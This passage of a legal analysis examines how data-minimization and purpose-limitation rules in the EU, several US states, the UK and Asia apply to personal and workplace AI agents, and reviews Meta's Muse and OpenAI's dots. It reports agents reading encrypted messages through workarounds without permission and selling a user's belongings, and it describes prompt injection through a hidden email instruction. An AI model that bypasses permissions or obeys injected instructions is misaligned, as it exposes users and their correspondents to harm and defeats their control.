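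When processing is based on consent, the AEPD suggests letting people choose which categories of data, types of processing and recipients they agree to, and change their minds at any time. It also expects controllers not to let agents give consent automatically without some control. If Clara's agent clicks "accept all" on an airline's website, the airline can hardly say that she made an informed choice. The ICO warns that complex data flows make it harder to remove information after someone withdraws consent. Clara's agent, for example, may have saved details in its memory and passed them to other services.

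### The household exemption

Clara could also argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to her. Article 2(2)(c), in *Chapter I General provisions*, excludes what individuals do with personal data as part of a "purely personal or household activity". Such activity has no connection to a profession or business, and could include correspondence, keeping addresses and social networking, according to gdpr-info.eu's *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities*.

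Chen, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Who is responsible for data processing in smart homes?*, trace the household exemption to a Swedish law of 1982 and find three reasons for it in official documents. Full data protection duties would be unfair to private individuals, mostly unnecessary because the risk to others is small, and invasive because anyone mentioned in a diary could demand to see it.

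The EU's highest court first considered the exemption in *Lindqvist*, under the directive that preceded the GDPR. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, set up web pages at home in 1998 about herself and 18 colleagues. She described their jobs and hobbies, and mentioned that one of them had injured her foot and was working part-time. A Swedish court fined her 4,000 kronor, about €450. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003), the Court of Justice held that the pages were not a purely personal activity because she had made the data accessible to "an indefinite number of people", as quoted by Out-Law News. It also held that the remark about the foot was health data.

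*Ryneš* concerned a home security camera whose footage was not published. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put the camera under his eaves after attackers had repeatedly broken his family's windows. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. When someone broke another window with a catapult in October 2007, the recording made it possible to identify two suspects. One of them questioned whether the camera was legal, and the Czech data protection authority fined Ryneš. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-212/13* (2014) reads the household exemption narrowly. It excludes a camera that films a public space, because the camera points outward from the private setting. Ryneš could still argue that he had a legitimate interest in protecting his family.

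One paragraph of the judgment, which EU Law Radar's *Case C-212/13, Ryneš* reproduces in full, helps Clara. In it, the court accepted that correspondence and address books are purely personal even if they "incidentally concern" other people's private lives. Reading and answering private mail does not obviously stop being correspondence when software does it.

Clara's agent sends her friends' messages to a company's servers, so she may not qualify for the household exemption. Chen and colleagues found that, as of 2020, the court had never accepted a claim to the exemption, and they conclude that passing personal data outside the domestic sphere is enough to lose it. But they also think people who exchange private messages on social media may be exempt even though the platform is not. Recital 18 supports that second view. Under its last sentence, the GDPR still applies to companies that "provide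 the means" for household activities, a rule that would be pointless if using such a company ended the exemption.

Clara is therefore probably exempt while her agent sorts mail, writes to friends and books holidays, but other external actions could change that. If it posts her friends' news on a public page, she is in Lindqvist's position. If she works as a freelance translator and the agent also writes to her clients, that part of its work is professional. If she tells it to watch what a neighbor posts online and keep a file on him, it arguably resembles Ryneš's camera. The Data Protection Commission's *What is the household exemption?* mentions the first two limits, publication and commercial use, but a user who lets an agent act freely may not notice when it crosses them.

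### Who is the controller of a personal agent?

The company that runs the agent cannot claim the exemption, because it is not a natural person and sells the service commercially. But recital 18 applies the GDPR only to "controllers or processors" and does not settle which the company is. The difference matters because the controller is responsible for purpose limitation and data minimization. If Clara is the only controller and the exemption covers her, nobody is responsible for them.

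Clara is arguably the controller, since she chooses the tasks, decides which accounts to connect and can switch the agent off. *AI-driven Personalized Privacy Assistants* (2025), a review of research on software that helps people make privacy choices, describes users who run an assistant on their own devices as likely controllers or joint controllers. The AEPD also classes a company that supplies a complete agent service as a processor. However, it assumes the customer is an organization that can compare suppliers, review contracts and document where data go. Its guidance expressly leaves domestic use aside, though it notes that compliance questions may arise there too. The AEPD adopted the Rule of 2 in the same guidance, so it has not applied the rule to personal agents like Clara's, even though its example of an agent that answers email closely resembles one.

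The case for treating the company as the controller is that it decides how much mail to index, what the agent remembers and for how long, and which outside services it may call, and Clara never sees these decisions. According to Bristows, regulators and courts tend to assign control to whoever is best placed to protect people, which will often be the developer because it can change the product for everyone. The firm also acknowledges the objection that the GDPR regulates data processing, not tool development. That objection is persuasive for a developer that sells software and never runs it, but much less so for a company that reads Clara's mail on its own servers. The ICO doubts that members of the public have the knowledge or skills to govern an agent without help, and expects most of them to get their assistants from outside providers.

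The third possibility is joint control, which the European Commission defines as two or more parties deciding together why and how to process data. They must then agree who is responsible for what. Bristows suggests that court decisions have prepared the way for this solution, and adds drily that it avoids having to answer the question. Chen and colleagues worry that ordinary users could become jointly liable for a device they hardly understand. For a private user like Clara, the household exemption would remove that liability and leave the company responsible for its share.

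The most convincing approach follows the decisions each party makes. Clara determines what she asks for, while the company determines the index, the memory and the default settings. If it uses her mail for its own ends, such as training its models, it is plainly the controller for that. Applied to different arrangements, this approach gives the following results:

| Arrangement | Clara's position | The supplier's position |
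|---|---|---|
| A company runs the agent for her private tasks | Probably exempt | Probably a controller, alone or jointly |
| She runs the agent and its model on her own computer for private tasks | Probably exempt | Probably has no duties if it only sold her the software |
| She uses a company's agent for her translation business | Controller | Processor or joint controller |
| Her employer provides the agent for work | Acts for her employer, the controller | Processor or joint controller |

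In the last two cases, the supplier can't settle its role by pointing to the technology. *AI Agents Under EU Law* treats the choice between controller, processor and joint controller as a legal analysis that a provider serving business clients must document. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the law treats the agent as the controller's instrument, which settles who is liable for the processing but not whether an action was authorized, proportionate or reversible. If Clara's agent buys a €900 ticket she didn't want, she needs to know whether the purchase met those three conditions.

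### The other 1,500 people

Only Clara has agreed to the agent, but the mailbox also contains other people's data. She cannot consent for them. Many of them are unlikely to know that the agent exists, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission has also pointed out. The company therefore needs another legal basis for processing their data.

The Board's guidelines on payment services again address the closest problem regulators have worked out in detail. When a company shows a user the payments into her account, it also processes data about the people who paid her, whom the Board calls "silent parties". The Board accepts that the company may have a legitimate interest in processing their data to perform its contract with the user, but the silent parties' reasonable expectations limit that interest. The company needs safeguards, including technical measures that prevent other uses and, if feasible,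 encryption. It should also leave out details the service doesn't need, which may include a silent party's identity or account number.

The Board rules out reusing silent parties' data for other purposes, such as marketing, unless EU or national law provides for it. The company cannot ask these people for consent, because it would have to process their data to contact them and has no legal basis for doing so. It also cannot argue that a new purpose is compatible with the old one, since these people have no relationship with the company and may not know it has their data. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a technology trade association, asked the Board to let companies make their own assessments and objected that a narrow view of legitimate interests would obstruct fraud detection and product improvement. The Board kept its strict position in the final text.

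Suppose Clara's sister Ines writes to suggest dinner on Friday and mentions that she starts chemotherapy on Monday. If the agent checks Clara's calendar and proposes a time, it does roughly what Ines would expect of Clara herself. If the company adds Ines's message to a profile of her or uses it to choose advertisements, the Board's reasoning would count against that use.

The analogy is weaker because a bank record has a few fixed fields, so a company can decide in advance to leave some out, whereas Ines's message mixes the dinner and the illness in one paragraph. Her message may also describe people who have never written to Clara.

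Payments law also restricts each service to what the user has explicitly requested, much as some US state laws do for consumer products. The Board relied partly on these restrictions when it excluded compatible uses. No equivalent law imposes them on mailbox agents, so the company could at least attempt the ordinary compatibility test under Article 6(4). It would still have to explain why people with whom it has no relationship should expect the new use.

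Finally, an account overview shows information only to the user who asked for it, whereas Clara's agent can send what it has read to someone else. It might tell a restaurant that Ines needs a quiet table because she is ill. Ines would have reason to object even if Clara found this helpful.

The company would ordinarily have to inform the correspondents as well, because Article 14 applies when a controller gets data from someone other than the person concerned. The article makes an exception when informing people would take disproportionate effort. The company would probably invoke it rather than write to 1,500 strangers, but would then have to publish the information. The agent could also state in its replies that software reads the mailbox, which would take little effort and reach some of the correspondents.

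### Illness, beliefs and sexuality in ordinary mail

Ines's remark about chemotherapy is special category data, so the company needs an exception under Article 9, and the exceptions do not include contract or legitimate interest. For payment services, the Board found that only explicit consent and a law serving a substantial public interest were usable exceptions. Clara can give explicit consent for her own medical letters. The ICO doubts that such consent will be easy to obtain for agents unless people have a genuine choice, such as a version of the service that works without the sensitive data. Neither exception readily covers Ines, who has not consented.

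The court has also interpreted the category broadly. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which a public ethics body published officials' declarations of interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Together, the couple's names can reveal their sexuality. The court held that Article 9 also covers data that reveal such information indirectly. On that basis, a hotel booking for two, a donation receipt or a calendar entry for Friday prayers may all be sensitive. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the court added that if a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

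Applied literally, these rulings would make it almost impossible for a company to run an agent on anyone's mailbox. They would also threaten ordinary webmail, since a mail provider stores Ines's message too, and lawmakers can hardly have intended that. *GC and Others*, a 2019 case about Google's search results, may support a narrower reading. The court applied Article 9 to a search engine only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. According to Europrivacy, the Board suggested in draft guidelines on web scraping, open for comment until 30 October 2026, that this reasoning may be relevant to sensitive data that a controller collects incidentally. The controller would need measures to prevent collecting and spreading such data. The Board stressed that there is no general exemption and that each case must be assessed individually.

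This reasoning could protect an agent that comes across the chemotherapy while looking for a dinner date. It gives much less protection to one that saves "Ines has cancer" in its memory, because that agent has extracted the sensitive fact and kept it for later use. The same problem arises when an agent infers such facts. The ICO expects organizations to assess whether an agent might infer and use special category data, even if its purpose is unrelated. If it might, the organization needs an Article 9 exception or could restrict the agent's ability to do so. Clara's company could, for instance, stop the agent from saving other people's health details and require her approval before it mentions them to anyone.

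### When the user wants the bundle

Clara's wishes matter most when the agent uses only her own data. Each new job she gives it widens the purpose and therefore the data it needs. If she wants the agent to answer her mail and pay her bills, data minimization gives the company no reason to refuse the combination. Article 25(2) still requires the company to choose narrow defaults. It could start by giving the agent access to new messages only, and let Clara open the archive when a task requires it.

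Clara's wishes count for much less when the risk falls on the people who write to her. Suppose an email with a hidden instruction makes the agent forward messages from her sister Ines to a stranger. Clara may have accepted that risk for her own secrets, but she had no authority to accept it for Ines's. The company's security duty under Article 32 covers everyone whose data it processes, so it must judge its safeguards by the possible harm to all 1,501 people. This is a good reason to let the agent send mail only to addresses Clara has approved, even if she would prefer no limit.

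The argument works only while a company is responsible. If Clara moves the agent and its model to her own computer and uses them privately, the agent can still read the same messages and send them to the same stranger, yet the GDPR probably binds nobody. Chen and colleagues point out that other privacy laws still protect the confidentiality of communications. But those laws mainly protect messages from outsiders, so they may not help Ines, who sent hers to Clara.

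## Data minimization rules outside the European Union

Maryland requires the company behind an AI agent to justify the data it collects by the product the customer asked for. Under the GDPR, the justification is based on a purpose that the controller specifies. California's test is based on what people expect, and the test in most other US states with privacy laws is based on what the company has disclosed. An agent with wide access and freedom to act can pass one of these tests and fail another.

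### Maryland and the product a consumer requested

Maryland's governor signed the Online Data Privacy Act in May 2024. The Act took effect on 1 October 2025 but does not apply to processing before 1 April 2026, according to the *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act Summary* (2024) from CCIA, a technology trade association. The Act covers companies that handled the data of at least 35,000 Maryland consumers in the previous year, and some smaller companies that sell data. It would cover the retailer if at least 35,000 of its 200,000 customers lived in Maryland.

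The law enacted by the Maryland General Assembly (2024) limits the collection of personal data to what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" for a specific product or service requested by the person the data describe. For sensitive data, such as data on religion, sexual orientation or health, collection, processing and sharing must all be "strictly necessary" for that product or service. Companies may not sell sensitive data. Byte Back's *Maryland Legislature Passes Consumer Data Privacy Bill* (2024) traces this two-level approach to the American Data Privacy Protection Act, a federal bill that Congress never passed.

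Maryland's ordinary minimization rule applies to the "collection" of data, which limits its effect on agents. The retailer collected its 200,000 records when customers bought goods, and it collects nothing new by letting an agent open them. Its lawyers could therefore argue that the rule does not cover standing access to ordinary order records. In the EU, Article 25(2) of the GDPR covers the accessibility of data that a company already holds.

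The retailer would still need consent to process data for a purpose that is neither reasonably necessary to the purposes it disclosed nor compatible with them. Its security practices would also have to suit the volume and nature of the data, which gives a regulator some basis for objecting to an agent that can access all of it. The collection rule would matter if the agent collected new data, for instance by searching a customer's social media pages to check her claim about a lost parcel.

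### A requested assistant that does everything

Clara's agent collects data, because it copies her mail to the company's servers. Suppose she signed up for an assistant that reads her mail, keeps her calendar, pays her bills and deals with whatever else comes up. The agent needs 25 of her 40,000 messages for a trip to Lisbon, but it arguably needs all of them to do everything she signed up for, since any message might call for a reply or a payment.

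The company therefore has a good argument that the whole bundle satisfies the Maryland test. The Act does not limit how broad a product a consumer may request, and the company decides which products to offer. It can increase the amount of data that counts as necessary by adding features.

A regulator could answer that a general-purpose assistant is not a "specific" product, and that each errand is a separate request. TrueVault's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act*, a guide from a seller of compliance software, describes the rule's implications as not entirely clear. The company's reading, that the assistant itself is the requested product, seems more natural because the Act refers to maintaining a product as well as providing it, which fits a subscription better than an errand. "Specific" may then mean only that the company must point to the product the consumer chose, not to another service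 it wants to run on her data.

Even on that reading, the data must be proportionate, so the company would have trouble justifying a continuous record of Clara's location if she travels twice a year. Under the stricter test, reading her medical letters is strictly necessary if she asked the agent to manage her appointments, but using them to build a health profile for better restaurant suggestions is not.

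The Act is lenient about external actions that a consumer wants. An earlier version of the bill, the Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* (2024), excludes disclosures the consumer directs from its definition of a sale of data. It also excludes cases in which the consumer "intentionally uses the controller to interact with a third party", which fairly describes using an agent. Clara's agent could therefore tell a hotel that she uses a wheelchair without this counting as a sale of sensitive data by the company. But the exclusion only determines whether a disclosure is a sale, so it gives the company no defense if poor security lets someone hijack the agent and send the same fact to a stranger.

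The rule is harder to satisfy for messages from Clara's sister Ines, because the product must be one requested by the person the data describe, and Ines requested nothing. Read literally, the rule would stop the company from collecting Ines's messages even if Clara wanted them collected. That reading would also prohibit ordinary webmail, so Maryland's enforcers are unlikely to adopt it. They could treat a letter to Clara as also Clara's data, but that would leave Ines with little protection. People who write to Clara as part of their jobs have even less protection, because the bill's definition of a consumer excludes anyone acting in a commercial or employment context.

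### California and what people expect

California's rule covers more of what an agent does with data. Section 1798.100(c) of the Civil Code applies to a business's collection, use, retention and sharing of personal information. Each must be reasonably necessary and proportionate. The state's privacy agency explains this test in binding regulations (CPPA, 2026).

The purpose must first be consistent with what consumers reasonably expect. Those expectations depend on their relationship with the business, the kind and amount of information, its source, how clearly the business discloses the purpose, and whether the involvement of other companies is apparent. In one of the agency's examples, a person who gives a communication app her contact list to call someone expects the app to use the list to connect that call. Similarly, a person who gives an agent access to her mailbox to find a hotel booking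 would not expect the agent to study her friendships.

In another example, the retailer's sharing is easier to justify because customers expect an online shop to give their address to a delivery company. They may not expect it to share information with a service provider whose role they cannot see, which is a problem for agents that call outside services partway through a task.

A business may also use the information for another purpose it has disclosed, if that purpose is compatible with the context in which it collected the information. The agency sees a strong link between providing a service and repairing errors in it, but a weak one between storing someone's files and using them to develop unrelated facial recognition. Its view on repairing errors is close to the EU court's reasoning in *Digi*. The business needs consent for any purpose that fails this test, and even then it may use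 only what is necessary and proportionate for the purpose the person agreed to. If Clara consented to "everything", the company would still have to show what it needs.

To judge necessity and proportionality, California considers three factors:

- the minimum personal information needed for the purpose
- the possible negative impacts on consumers
- the safeguards the business has added to address those impacts

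The last two factors could make an agent's ability to act part of the minimization test. The GDPR's data minimization principle does not distinguish between an agent that proposes a refund and one that pays it. A California regulator could accept the retailer's six fields for an agent that only drafts replies, but object to the same fields for an agent that a stranger's email could trick into sending them out. The retailer could respond by letting the agent send messages only to addresses on the order. The agency's own examples concern location data that reveal visits to a doctor, and safeguards such as encryption and automatic deletion, so applying the factors to agents is an inference. The text supports it, and Maryland's collection rule has no equivalent factors.

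California also treats the contents of a person's letters, emails and text messages as sensitive personal information unless the business is their intended recipient. That exception covers a complaint sent to the retailer, but not a letter from Ines that reaches the company running Clara's agent. Consumers have a right to ask businesses to limit how they use and disclose sensitive information. Ines might be able to invoke that right, but she would first have to find out that the agent exists.

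California's rules on automated decisions are narrower than Article 22 of the GDPR. They define a significant decision as one about financial or lending services, housing, education, work or health care. If the retailer's agent closed a customer's account on suspicion of fraud, that would probably not count as a significant decision in California, but it might well count as one in the EU.

### The weaker rule in most other states

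The Future of Privacy Forum (2025), a think tank, distinguishes procedural from substantive data minimization. A procedural rule limits a company's data to what it needs for the purposes it has disclosed, while a substantive rule like Maryland's limits the data to what it needs to provide the product someone requested. Most US states with comprehensive privacy laws have procedural rules. Colorado's, for example, requires data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is reasonably necessary for the specified purposes.

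That wording is almost the same as the GDPR's, but the GDPR does not accept a vague purpose. Privacy advocates complain that the procedural rule lets a company use data for any reason it mentions in a privacy notice. For example, a company could disclose that its assistant "reads and acts on information in all connected accounts", and almost anything in those accounts would then be necessary for the disclosed purpose.

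Maryland's legislature has considered moving to this model through *House Bill 1365*, which proposed tying data minimization to the purposes of processing instead of to a requested product. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, opposed the bill in testimony that called the change simple but fundamental.

For an assistant like Clara's, the change might matter less than the group feared. She requested the broad product and the company disclosed the broad purpose, so the bundle can pass under either rule. The rules give different results when the company wants the data for itself. It could disclose that it reads mail to develop new products, but in Maryland it would have no basis for collecting mail for that purpose because nobody requested it.

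The procedural rule does limit what a company can collect if it has described its purpose narrowly. If the retailer's notice mentions only handling complaints about orders, collecting customers' dates of birth for its agent is no easier to justify in Colorado than in Spain. But the rule encourages vague notices, because the retailer could avoid the limit by writing a broader one.

### The United Kingdom after the 2025 Act

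The UK kept the GDPR's minimization rule, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not change it. The Act did loosen the rules on new uses of data and on automated decisions.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 8A to the UK GDPR, setting rules for using personal data for new purposes. A controller still weighs much the same factors as under Article 6(4) of the EU GDPR to decide whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. But the Act also lists purposes that count as compatible without this assessment, including preventing or detecting crime, responding to emergencies, protecting vulnerable people and collecting taxes.

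Suppose the retailer's agent searches old orders for signs of refund fraud. In the EU, the retailer would normally have to weigh the factors. In the UK, it could skip that assessment if the search was necessary to prevent crime. Marketing isn't on the list, so the retailer would still need an assessment before its agent added a personalized offer to a reply. The Act also restricts when a controller can skip the assessment for data it originally collected on the basis of consent.

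The UK now permits most of the solely automated decisions that Article 22 of the EU GDPR restricts. The controller can rely on almost any legal basis, including legitimate interests, as long as it tells the person about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

The older, stricter rule still applies to decisions that rely even partly on special category data. A British retailer could let its agent close accounts without meeting one of the EU exceptions. But if a customer explained a late claim by saying she had been in the hospital, and the agent took this into account, the stricter rule would apply. An agent that reads free text will regularly encounter such remarks, so the retailer would have to keep them out of the decision or send those cases to a person.

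The Act therefore gives agents more freedom to make decisions without expanding their access to data. The ICO's early view that an organization must justify what its agent can access is based on the part of the law that the Act did not change.

### Türkiye and Singapore

Türkiye's data protection authority, the KVKK, published a document on agents on 12 March 2026, which Mutlu's *Personal Data Protection Authority Publishes the Document Titled “Agentic AI”* (2026) describes as a general assessment. According to Egemenoglu's *Approaches Of Turkish And International Authorities To Agentic AI* (2026), the KVKK warns that an agent may bring in unforeseen datasets and that the scope of its processing may vary over time. The KVKK is also concerned about agents reusing data from one task in another. Mondaq's *The Turkish DPA Published a Guideline on Agentic AI Systems* adds that new uses may no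 longer fit the legal basis on which the controller first relied.

The KVKK's advice on agents' actions is more general. It recommends meaningful human participation and a balance between autonomy and oversight, but the summaries list no specific actions that need approval. A company could follow this advice and still run an agent that combines broad data access with external actions.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is more concrete about permissions. It comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency for the digital sector. MDDI announced it on 22 January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework recommends measures for deploying agents responsibly, and CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide.

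Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI advises companies to choose suitable uses for agents and limit their powers from the start, including their autonomy and their access to tools and data, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*. Conventus Law's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the framework calls for least-privilege access and for human approval at significant checkpoints or before sensitive actions. Approval requests should also be easy to understand.

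Singapore's advice starts from least privilege, so it covers permissions that data minimization does not, such as the size of the refunds an agent may pay. But it limits each permission only to what the job requires, so it would allow an agent to combine permissions if the job needs each one and a person approves the sensitive steps.

### South Korea and Hong Kong

Kyung Hee Song, chair of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, has proposed the narrowest measure of necessity. She told reporters on 7 December 2026 that an agent should access only the minimum information it needs to carry out an instruction, and warned that access beyond that could amount to collecting data without consent (안, 2026, *송경희 개보위원장 "AI 에이전트, 최소한의 개인정보에만 접근해야*). If Clara told her agent to gather her Lisbon bookings, this measure would suggest reading the 25 messages and not the 40,000. It would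 be harder to apply to a standing instruction such as "answer my mail".

Her remarks are not a rule. The commission planned to publish its guide to agents later in December, mainly to clarify how the existing privacy law applies. It had already warned in March that an agent's authority could expand unintentionally as the agent links services, according to MLex's *South Korean regulator explores privacy risks from emerging agentic AI systems* (2026).

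In July, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC, 2026) issued guidelines on AI in public institutions. The guidelines cover systems that link databases to analyze information and make recommendations, though they are not specifically about agents. The commission advises institutions to check their legal basis before connecting to outside databases, give staff and systems different levels of access, and apply purpose limitation to whatever the AI infers.

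For the agent guide, Byoung-Pil Kim, a professor at KAIST, studied 15 organizations that develop or use AI. They named excessive permissions and prompt injection among the main risks (방, 2026, *AI에이전트 시대, 프라이버시보호는?*). People usually gave final approval for payments, transfers to outsiders, and changes to personal data or permissions (최, 2026, *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대⋯"정보 승인·책임 기준 세워야*).

Seven organizations were unsure how much of a user's authority they could pass to an agent. Six were unsure for what purposes they could use information an agent had generated or combined. Kim wants the guide to specify which tasks an agent may perform without approval. The study covered only 15 organizations, too few to show what Korean companies do in general, and Kim, not the commission, made the recommendations.

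In detailed guidance published in August 2026, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner (PCPD, 2026) advised organizations to set clear rules limiting the information and systems an agent may access for a specific purpose. The PCPD also advised giving an agent the minimum rights for the task at hand and never those of a system administrator. Like the ICO, the PCPD rejects collecting data just because they might be useful later.

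Hong Kong's rule on purpose leaves less room for argument than the GDPR's. Under its Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance, any use that is neither the original purpose nor directly related to it requires the person's consent. A retailer that wanted its agent to add a personalized offer to a reply would have to show that marketing was directly related to the sale, or get the customer's consent. It could not rely on a balance of five factors, as it could try to do under the GDPR.

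The PCPD also gives unusually specific advice about actions. It recommends that a person keep final control over high-stakes, irreversible or atypical ones, such as sending personal data to third parties or permanently deleting them. If the retailer followed this advice, a hijacked agent could not email a customer's address to a stranger without an employee's approval. The agent could still do routine work such as replying to the customer about her own order, since that would not be a transfer to a third party. This advice is close to the AEPD's Rule of 2 for the most dangerous combination, although the PCPD presents its guidance as general reference material.

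The PCPD also applies its recommendations on excessive collection, accuracy, retention, new purposes and security to individuals who process personal data with an agent. It would therefore advise Clara to limit what her agent can access. The recommendation that lists transfers and deletions applies only to organizations, but the security recommendation also calls for human control where an agent's decisions may significantly affect someone.

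### The tests side by side

| Regime | Test | Status | Effect on a broad bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Collection must be necessary for the product requested; strict necessity for sensitive data | Binding | May allow a requested assistant; other people's data are a problem |
| California | Use must match expectations and be proportionate, given possible harm and safeguards | Binding | Could restrict a bundle with weak safeguards |
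| Most other states with privacy laws | Data must be necessary for the disclosed purposes | Binding | Little, if the company discloses a broad purpose |
| United Kingdom | GDPR necessity test, with looser rules on new uses and automated decisions | Binding | Limits access much as in the EU; allows more automated decisions |
| Türkiye | Watch for unforeseen data and new uses; keep meaningful human oversight | Advisory | No specific limit |
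| Singapore | Least privilege, with approval before sensitive actions | Advisory | Narrows both access and action |
| South Korea | Minimum data for each instruction | Chair's remarks; guide due in December 2026 | Would narrow access |
| Hong Kong | Access limited by purpose; human control of high-stakes actions | Advisory guidance on a binding law | Would stop unsupervised transfers of personal data to third parties |

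## How companies limit agents, and how well the limits work

None of these laws specifies which settings a company must build into its agent. By December 2026, Meta and OpenAI were offering personal agents in the EU, and OpenAI also supplied agents to workplaces. The two companies limit their agents mainly by asking users to choose permissions and approve important actions. Researchers have also been working on software that withholds or removes data a task does not need.

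### Meta's Muse

Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026 and in the EU on 7 December, three days after Ireland's regulator announced its talks with technology companies. Each agent runs on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) in Meta's cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), users choose which apps to connect and how much access to allow. For example, they can let Muse only read email, or both read and send it.

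Meta's personal AI agent, Muse, asks for approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. The agent proposes an action, and a separate system called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or time period. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small step may start approving them reflexively, so Muse can carry out lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorized.

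Meta designed Muse assuming that an attacker may already be influencing the agent, according to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* by Meta engineer Sheasha (2026). The agent can use passwords without seeing them, and Meta pays up to $130,000 for a report of a prompt injection that succeeds against one user. Sheasha still expects Muse to make mistakes, but fewer and less damaging ones.

A separate setting controls whether Meta trains on a user's interactions with Muse, and it is on by default in the standard version, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026). If a user turns it off, Meta also stops using earlier interactions for future development. Even when the setting is on, Meta does not train on interactions that contain private messages, such as emails. It also does not share Muse conversations with its advertising systems.

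Several of these choices fit the GDPR well. Because users connect accounts one at a time, the agent starts with narrow access, as Article 25(2) requires. A separate training switch also makes sense, since improving Meta's models is a different purpose from running Clara's errands. But if the switch is on by default, leaving it on is too ambiguous to count as consent. Meta would need another legal basis, most likely legitimate interests, and would have to show that it needs these conversations and that users' interests do not outweigh its own. Users could then use the switch to exercise their right to object under Article 21.

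Meta leaves private messages out of training, which comes close to the European Data Protection Board's strict position on "silent parties" in payment services. But this exclusion may not cover what users tell the agent about other people. If Clara tells Muse that her sister Ines starts chemotherapy on Monday, the remark is part of Clara's conversation with the agent, not a private message, so Meta could apparently still use it for training.

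Meta advertises that Muse can remember the dietary restrictions of a user's friends when it sends dinner invitations. These restrictions can reveal an illness or a religion, so they may be special category data under the EU Court of Justice's broad reading of Article 9 of the GDPR. The friends have not consented to Meta storing this data.

The read permission is also broad. If Clara wants Muse to collect her Lisbon bookings, a permission that expires after the trip limits how long Muse can read her mail. But unless her mail service can restrict Muse to certain folders or senders, the permission still covers all 40,000 messages when the task needs only 25.

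Early reports suggest that users do not always understand what they have allowed. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse in the EU* that at least one user unintentionally gave Muse permission to sell his belongings on Facebook Marketplace, and that Muse sold them and arranged a pickup at his home address. Hutchinson also cites a Reuters report that Muse agents had used technical workarounds to read encrypted messages in apps such as Signal without explicit permission. Clearer wording might have prevented the sale, but it would not stop an agent from bypassing permissions. Under the Bulgarian tax agency judgment, a court would look at how permission controls worked in practice, so Meta could not defend itself by describing the settings menu.

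### OpenAI's Dots

OpenAI launched Dots, its always-on personal agents, on 29 September 2026 and opened them to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. They are available in the EU, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. A dot has its own computer, works in the apps its user connects, and starts with context from ChatGPT's memory. If Clara asked ChatGPT about a rash last spring, her dot might have that information when it books her holiday. Purpose limitation restricts this kind of reuse, even within one company.

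Users choose what a dot may do on its own. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes user-set preferences called Custom Rules and a separate check before a dot acts. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists the approvals ChatGPT may offer for connected apps. A user can allow one action, allow future low-risk actions in the same account or, for some personal accounts, always allow supported actions. Choosing "always allow" spares the user repeated requests but removes the supervision that the AEPD's Rule of 2 depends on.

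Since 2 December, a dot can also sign in to websites with its user's saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) notes that the user approves only the login. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. OpenAI's model does not see passwords that the user keeps in the password manager 1Password.

These measures protect the password better than they limit the data a dot can reach. If Clara approves a login to an online shop so that her dot can check one delivery, the dot may also be able to see her addresses, past orders and saved cards until the session ends. The GDPR would call for a narrower method if it worked as well, such as a tracking link that shows only the delivery status.

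OpenAI says personal plans have a separate training setting, "Improve the model for everyone", which covers eligible conversations. Turning it off does not rule out other uses of the data. If a user connects Gmail and has memory switched on, OpenAI may use eligible information from her mail to personalize ChatGPT, according to its *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*. After the *Mousse* judgment on train tickets, OpenAI would have difficulty relying on its contract with the user to justify this personalization, unless she had asked for a personalized assistant.

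### A workplace assistant

OpenAI also lets organizations build workspace agents for their staff. These agents can use attached files, connected apps, their memory if it is switched on, and messages in a Slack channel if they work there. Permissions in the source systems and the features administrators have enabled determine how much data an agent can reach, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. By default, a person must approve actions that change something, but the agent's builder can alter this requirement. OpenAI does not by default train its models on data from business workspaces.

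The employer is normally the controller, so it is responsible for what an agent sends even if an employee built the agent and switched off approval for outgoing email. An employer that wants to rely on approval as a safeguard should restrict who can change that setting.

Administrators can also overestimate what a restriction covers. OpenAI warns that controls on an app's actions do not necessarily restrict what ChatGPT retrieves from synced data, which it has copied from a connected source. If an administrator stops an agent from opening files in a cloud drive, the agent may still be able to retrieve their contents from the copy. To limit access under Article 25(2), the employer has to check access through both the app's actions and the synced data.

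### How to justify each data source

A supplier's permission menu shows what an agent can connect to, but the deploying company has to work out what the agent needs. Webber advises companies to assess every data field before deployment, then record and enforce the results. A company might find, for instance, that totals work as well as individual transactions.

Webber also recommends that companies give agents limited accounts of their own, provide data only for the short period a task requires, and then delete the data or revoke access. If a company has to keep data longer, it should document its legal justification and set a retention period, often about 30 days. It should write the same limits into its contracts with vendors and check regularly that data has been deleted. When an agent calls a service abroad, the company can often keep the detailed records in its own country and send only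 a yes-or-no answer, a token that doesn't identify anyone, or a total.

For the retailer's refund agent, the written record might begin like this:

| Data source | Why the agent needs it | Less revealing alternative | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
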